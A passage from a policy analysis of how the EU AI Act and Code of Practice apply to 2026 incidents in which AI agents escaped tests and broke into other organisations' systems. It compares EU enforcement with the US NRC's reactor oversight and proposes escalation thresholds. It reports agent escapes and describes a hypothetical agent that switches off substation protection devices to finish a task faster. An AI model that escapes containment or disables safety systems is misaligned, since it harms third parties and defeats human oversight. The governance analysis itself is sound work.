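No reported indicator or threshold seems to have triggered any of these steps. The compute threshold mattered only indirectly, because it is the usual reason a company has systemic-risk duties. The five-day deadline applies to the company that reports a breach and does not commit the Commission to a response. There is also no public sign of a qualified alert. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, however, the scientific panel's members were worried at their October meeting that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate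 security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offence was the only threshold that a company reported crossing, and crossing it had no visible effect on the case. None of the accounts of the October requests mentions Astra's result. The requests concern what earlier models did in tests rather than Astra's capabilities.

Without a rule, it is also hard to tell why the Commission treated some companies differently. Google's disclosure closely resembled Anthropic's, since both companies' models had entered three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, yet Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed its case about seven weeks later, so the AI Office may have reached it later. The AI Office may also have been satisfied with what Google supplied, or have sent a request that nobody has reported.

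### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The main legal obstacle for the Commission is Article 2(8) of the AI Act. This excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. (Article 2(6) has a separate exemption for models that serve only scientific research, but it hardly fits models that a company intends to sell.)

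Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent's escape counts as the company putting it into service.

The Act's text supports him on that last point. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use and for its intended purpose. A company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the agent's intended purpose.

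Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious, and told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. Gori sees a difficulty because the Act is product legislation. It relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", which do not suit a model that has never formally been on sale but has already interacted with real systems.

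The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it does not show that the AI Act contains one. Nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exemption when a test has effects outside the company. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but that definition helps determine what a provider must assess, not when the Act starts to apply.

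#### Testing in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. A test that reaches a real company's servers seems at first sight to fit that description. The argument is strongest in the case of Anthropic, whose models were connected to the internet while Anthropic believed they were in a simulation.

But the Act's definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. Article 3(57) defines it as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital that tries out diagnostic software on real patients would be a typical case. Neither company set out to do anything like this. The definition also covers only AI systems, although an agent probably counts as one. A court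 would have to read the definition very broadly to include an accident.

Recital 97 supports the Commission slightly better. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The duties might therefore apply if an internal process did affect people's rights, for example by exposing the data of Hugging Face's users. However, the recital covers using a model, which is not quite the same as testing one, and it cannot override Article 2(8).

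#### Risks from development

The Commission can also argue from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. It told Soares that these duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from its main pre-training until the provider retires it. Bloomberg's sources used the same reasoning to say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

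The word "development" must have some effect, and the Commission's reading gives it one. Some duties also clearly apply before release, since a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. That deadline would make little sense if Article 2(8) suspended every duty until release.

Under a narrower reading, a company must have assessed the risks that arose during development by the time it places a model on the market. It would infringe Article 55 if it released a model without examining why an earlier version had attacked another organisation, but not if it never released the model. This reading fits both Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping, so a court might well prefer it to the Commission's.

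On the Commission's reading, the company can infringe the Act on the day of the break-in, even if the model is not yet on sale. The narrower reading rules out an infringement until the model goes on sale, so a developer would never have Article 55 obligations for its most dangerous models if it kept them for internal use.

#### The Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, whose commitments cover models still in development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Commission could examine whether the two companies have kept those commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

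Asking companies about the promises they made in the voluntary Code would be practical, and they would have little reason to object. But if the Act does not apply to an internal test, a breach of the Code during that test cannot by itself justify a fine. The Commission could still consider the breach when judging how the company handles its released models.

#### Models that were already on sale

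The Commission's task would be much easier if one of the models involved were already on the EU market. The exemption covers only activities before a model is placed on the market, so Article 55 would apply in full.

Whether a model is "already" on the market depends on what counts as the same model. Suppose a company releases a model in April, trains it further, and tests the new version in July. During the test, the new version breaks into another company's servers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, later training by the same provider generally belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so the July version would count as a model already on the market. If the company had built the July version from a new large pre-training run, it would be a new model, and the exemption could apply.

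The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the distinction is reasonable, because without it a company could avoid its duties by describing every update as a new product in development. The most important fact for the Commission to establish is therefore probably exactly which models were involved in each incident. The companies may already have identified them in their replies.

#### Asking questions and imposing penalties

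The dispute over the exemption matters more for fines than for the requests sent so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other systemic-risk models on the EU market and must keep those models secure. The AI Office can ask how they contain and monitor models to check that they comply, and the break-ins are relevant evidence even if the Act did not cover the tests. A company that refused to answer, citing Article 2(8), would be taking a considerable risk.

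A fine for the break-ins themselves would be harder to defend. The Commission would have to show either that the Act covered the test or that the company had broken a duty connected to a released model. The second argument looks safer. For example, weak containment in a test might show that a company had not adequately secured the infrastructure it also uses for its commercial models.

The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission could argue that it is only enforcing existing law. But it had promised to treat signatories leniently during the first year, and had indicated that fines would be for providers that were still not compliant on 2 August 2026. Both companies could cite these statements in their defence. The Commission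 would have a stronger case if it could show that the weaknesses behind the break-ins continued after 2 August.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. However, when he listed those powers for Soares, he described restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That leaves open what the office could do about an unreleased model.

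Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. He wants regulators to clarify which mitigation measures they could require, and suggests cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. This would address the cause of the break-ins more directly than a sales ban. To request this measure under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, and if the model were still in testing, the Commission would again have to show that the Act applied.

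Gori raised a related question about fault. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Regulators will have to decide whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want an escape, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining prevention seems to fit the AI Act better, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, and the Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as intent.

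## The EU and nuclear systems compared on one case

Suppose a nuclear plant and an AI provider each have two near misses, a late report and then a serious event in one year. The NRC's Action Matrix sets a minimum response to most of these problems. The EU rules give the European Commission a wider choice of responses but almost never require it to use any of them.

### The reactor

In February, a nuclear plant's backup cooling pump fails to start when needed, and a second pump takes over. In May, the second pump fails, and the first, now repaired, takes over. The plant sends a required report on the May failure two months late. In November, the plant loses outside power, neither pump starts, and the operators have to cool the reactor by other means.

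The colours below are assumptions, because the NRC would have to work out how much each failure added to the risk.

| Month | Event | Colour | Column | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | First pump fails | White | 2 | Supplemental inspection; a branch chief or division director meets the operator |
| May | Second pump fails | White | 2 | The same, and the operator should also analyse the two failures together |
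| August | Late report | None | 2 | Separate enforcement, normally with limited follow-up |
| November | Both pumps fail | Yellow | 3 | Broader supplemental inspection; the regional administrator meets senior management |

The plant cannot exclude the pump failures from the count by calling them self-identified, because under the NRC's manual a fault revealed by a failure does not qualify as self-identified. The second white finding still leaves the plant in Column 2, since white inputs no longer add up to a higher column.

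The late report has no colour because the NRC handles violations that affect its own regulatory work through separate enforcement. These violations do not change a plant's column unless they also involve a performance problem that the NRC can rate. After a single violation, inspectors normally only check that the plant has put it on its list of problems to correct. The NRC may carry out a fuller inspection after three of the least serious violations in the same area within 12 months, but it does not have to.

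After the November event, the NRC has to carry out the broader inspection, and the operator should examine whether a weak safety culture contributed. The reactor can keep running. A red rating would put the plant in Column 4. The operator would then normally meet the NRC's commissioners within six months and have outsiders assess its safety culture.

The rating can take months. If the NRC chose a yellow rating in February, the finding would still count from 1 October, the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it, so the plant would gain little by prolonging the discussion. The NRC can also act before the rating is final, because the manual does not limit its other powers.

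### The AI provider

The AI provider has signed the Code of Practice. Its systemic-risk model is on sale in the EU, so the case avoids the dispute over whether the Act covers internal tests. Power companies use the model as an agent for maintenance work.

In February, the agent tries to switch off a protective device at a substation to finish a task faster, and an engineer stops it. In May it tries the same thing at another company, and a software lock blocks it. In mid-August the provider approves an updated Model Report covering both events. The provider should send the report to the AI Office within five business days but takes 30. In November the agent succeeds in switching off the protection at a third company, and the resulting fault destroys equipment that will take months to replace.

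| Event | What the provider has to do | What the Commission may do | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First near miss | Consider it in its own risk assessment | Request information; evaluate the model for systemic risk | Nothing |
| Second near miss | Reassess its Framework if the events suggest that the risks are unacceptable; update the Model Report if they undermine its safety justification | The same | Nothing |
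| Late report | Send the report | Ask for an explanation; take the delay into account when it judges compliance | Nothing |
| Serious event | Report within two days of learning of the model's role; send updates and a final report; restrict or withdraw the model if it finds the risk unacceptable | Request a restriction or withdrawal; evaluate the model and then request mitigation; open proceedings for a fine | Nothing, though it must hear the provider if it requests a measure |

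The AI Office may not learn of either near miss until it receives the Model Report at the end of September, about seven months after the first near miss. If the provider decided that the near misses did not require an update, the AI Office might first learn of them from a follow-up report on the November event, because the Code does not require the initial incident report to cover patterns of near misses. The NRC's resident inspectors would probably know about a failed pump within days.

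The two systems are most similar in how they treat the late report, since neither sets a fixed consequence for it. The AI provider could have used the Code's extension of 15 business days. Providers commit to sending the Model Report under the Code, but the Act does not require it, so the delay alone would not justify a fine.

After the serious event, the Commission has stronger powers than the NRC. It could ask the provider on the same day to take the model off the EU market, whereas one yellow finding does not shut down a reactor. But the Commission could also do nothing without explaining why. To skip the inspection, the NRC would have to justify a deviation from the matrix.

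The EU rules come closest to forcing a response with the two-week deadline for deciding on a qualified alert, but the AI Office could still decide to do nothing.

### The five features

The EU regime is most precise about companies' duties, which it grades through the compute threshold and the Code's deadlines for incident reports. Developers grade each model's danger using their own risk tiers. The Commission's powers range from requesting information to having a model withdrawn from the market, but no rule links these powers to the compute threshold, the incident deadlines or the risk tiers.

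This leads to an uneven score on the five features of indicator-triggered escalation:

| Feature | Nearest EU provision | Does the EU have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular indicators | Code, Measures 1.3 and 7.6: yearly Framework reviews and six-monthly Model Reports, without common quantities | Partly |
| Published thresholds | Act, Article 51: 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which affects coverage but does not measure safety | Partly |
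| A rating of significance | None by the regulator. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the company picks the category of harm, which sets its deadline | No |
| A response fixed in advance | None. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act say what the Commission "may" do | No |
| A rule for returning to normal | Act, Article 93(3), and procedural regulation, Article 6, on closing cases; no test for lifting a restriction | Partly |

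The first score depends on the Code, so it would drop to "no" for a company such as Meta, which has not signed it. Without a rating on a common scale, the AI Office cannot commit to responding more strongly to worse incidents.

### Reasons to leave the response open

The Commission does not appear to have published a detailed argument against fixed responses, but its plans for supervision rely on judgement. In its answers on the Code, it writes that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. It is also ready to send more requests to companies that have not signed. This is a kind of preset rule, but it depends on whether a company has signed the Code rather than on its results, and the provider in the example would still be a signatory after two near misses.

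The Commission also seems satisfied with the Act as it is. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the Act a strong regulatory basis for handling the challenges of AI bots, according to a Politico report that Uuk summarised in October 2026.

The introduction to the Code's safety chapter offers better arguments. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories recognise that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and that finding the most effective ways to understand and ensure safety "remains an evolving challenge". Writing a fixed table would mean deciding which results matter before experts agree on how to measure them.

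Lawfare also treats the use of the powers as the AI Office's choice, but argues that the office should use them early and visibly. It suggests asking all signatories to show how they are meeting their commitments, which would create a routine baseline and expose gaps before they become accepted practice. It warns that if early dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the office was reluctant to confront them.

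The first requests, titled "Simple request for information" according to Mätzler, did not create such a baseline because the Commission left out some of the providers it was already talking to. The Commission could still create one without any change in the law.

The nuclear record partly supports people who distrust thresholds. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* reports that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only green results for the first quarter of 2002, which made it look like one of the best performers in the Midwest. The plant shut down that quarter with severe corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. The organisation still considers the Reactor Oversight Process better than its predecessor.

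Fixed responses also leave some room for judgement. The NRC (2017) described its decisions as "triggered directly" by threshold assessments, but it has also counted 23 deviations from the matrix since 2000. That is about one a year across the whole country, and each needed a stated reason. In one of them, in February 2015, the NRC approved placing the Monticello plant in Column 2 instead of Column 4.

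There is therefore a strong case for using judgement when deciding whether to withdraw a model, because a mistake would have serious consequences and the facts will differ each time. The case is much weaker when deciding whether to ask questions after a second near miss. An unnecessary letter is a small burden, and the AI Office could explain in a paragraph why it had not sent one.

### Proposals for adding thresholds

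*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, argues that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a company has met such a standard. The Code fits this description because it lets each company decide what risk is acceptable.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. It also says the Code requires quantitative risk indicators. In fact, signatories can estimate risks in words alone, which strengthens the paper's criticism.

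#### Two linked indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) has the most developed proposal. It is written for AI developers in general rather than for the AI Act, and it came out before the final Code. It uses two kinds of number:

- A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually through the model's capabilities. It can also track the outside world, such as criminals' use of language models.
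- A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work.

When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the developer must raise the control indicator to a target set in advance. The target comes from estimating the probability of each step in a harmful scenario.

Suppose a model passes a threshold of 60 successes on 100 hacking tasks, and its developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse it. If an attempt gets past the safeguards, the model finds a usable flaw half the time, and the victim's defences then fail one time in five. The developer is willing to accept one successful attack a year. If p is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, then:

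1,000 × p × 0.5 × 0.2 ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.01

The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 99 per cent of attempts. Such a target would have helped in judging OpenAI's Astra, whose refusal rate of 91.5 per cent had no public pass mark. But the target is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the victim's defences failed two times in five, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99.5 per cent of attempts.

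#### A ceiling on the remaining risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 6 per cent for its control indicators, partly because it did not systematically match containment measures to capability thresholds. The company already scored its risks out of 64 before and after safeguards. The paper suggests using the post-safeguard score as a control by setting a level it must stay below in each risk area.

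For instance, with a ceiling of 16, a company whose score rose from 12 to 20 after a near miss would have to add safeguards until the score fell below 16 again. Such a ceiling would be easy to introduce, but a company that did its own scoring could easily manipulate the result.

#### Comparable tests

A common threshold also requires comparable tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds little visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings, which is where the near misses in the example would get lost.

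One of GovAI's nine recommendations for improving the assessments is to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes, which typically give vetted users functions that others don't get. A model could meet a threshold for ordinary customers while vetted users had a more dangerous version.

Martino Lena's public taxonomy would be a lighter option, since it would not set any thresholds.

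#### A minimum response from the Commission

These proposals mostly concern what companies do. A small EU version of the Action Matrix would have to cover the Commission too. It could look like this:

| Indicator | Threshold | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses of the same kind with one model | Two within six months | Information request within 20 business days |
| Late documents | One that is more than ten business days late | Meeting with the provider's senior management |
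| Serious incidents | Any with a two-day or five-day deadline | An evaluation of the model, or published reasons for not doing one |

Under these rules, the AI Office would have questioned the provider in the example by June, about five months before the substation failed, and would have kept full discretion over mitigation, withdrawal and fines. The first row works only if companies have to report near misses promptly, which would need a separate change. Near misses would also need a narrow definition, such as an agent trying to switch off a safety system, to keep the number of reports manageable.

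### The legal route for each change

| Change | Instrument | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, common risk tiers, targets for safeguards | Revised Code | The AI Office leads the update; each signatory decides whether to sign |
| Advice on existing measures, such as how large a safety margin should be | AI Office guidance | The AI Office |
| Minimum responses by the Commission | Commission guidelines | The Commission |
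| Deadlines and publication rules for evaluations | Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states |
| A higher compute threshold | Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Near-miss reports from every provider, or a legal duty to respond | Amendment to the Act | Parliament and the Council |

AI Office guidance could have more influence than its informal status suggests. According to the Code's introduction, signatories will interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Under Measure 2.1, they must also take account of relevant information from the office or the scientific panel when they identify risks. The office could therefore publish common thresholds without reopening the Code, although Measure 4.1 would still let companies define their own tiers.

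The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's rules on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. It is a model for a similar report on risk tiers, which could suggest actual numbers.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* attributes the protein model's apparent exclusion from the rules to ambiguities in the Act and to the Commission's narrow reading of it. The Commission can change its reading on its own, but its guidelines cannot settle the ambiguities, which only the legislators or the EU's courts can do.

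Guidelines are better suited to governing the Commission's own conduct. EU courts generally expect it to follow its published enforcement guidelines unless it can justify an exception. Such exceptions would work much like the NRC's deviations.

An implementing act would be binding but narrower. For example, the European Commission could add a deadline for finishing an evaluation, using the same legal basis as for its procedural regulation. A rule requiring it to evaluate a model after certain incidents would be more doubtful, because the Act lets the Commission decide whether to evaluate. A rule requiring measures under Article 93, such as withdrawal, would be doubtful for the same reason.

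The Commission may have lost its power to give the Code general validity, which could have extended it to companies that had not signed. The older wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya includes this power, but what appears to be the amended version of *Article 56* does not. If the power is gone, making the Code's thresholds binding on every provider would require amending the Act. The last amendment, the Omnibus, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

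### The review of the Code

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, so the first review should happen by July 2027. The office can propose changes earlier in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The break-ins of 2026 arguably involve all three. The European Commission accepts that the Code will need periodic updates and says the office may propose a streamlined process for them.

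The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter also wanted regular reviews, for instance every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission's answers on the Code do not mention emergency updates.

The AI Office already has some material for a review. According to Uuk, on 16 November 2026 it presented a survey of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests.

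Signatories will have to decide whether to sign any updated version, so a company that disliked a new threshold could refuse. The Commission could publish guidelines on its own minimum responses before the review, without needing any company's signature.
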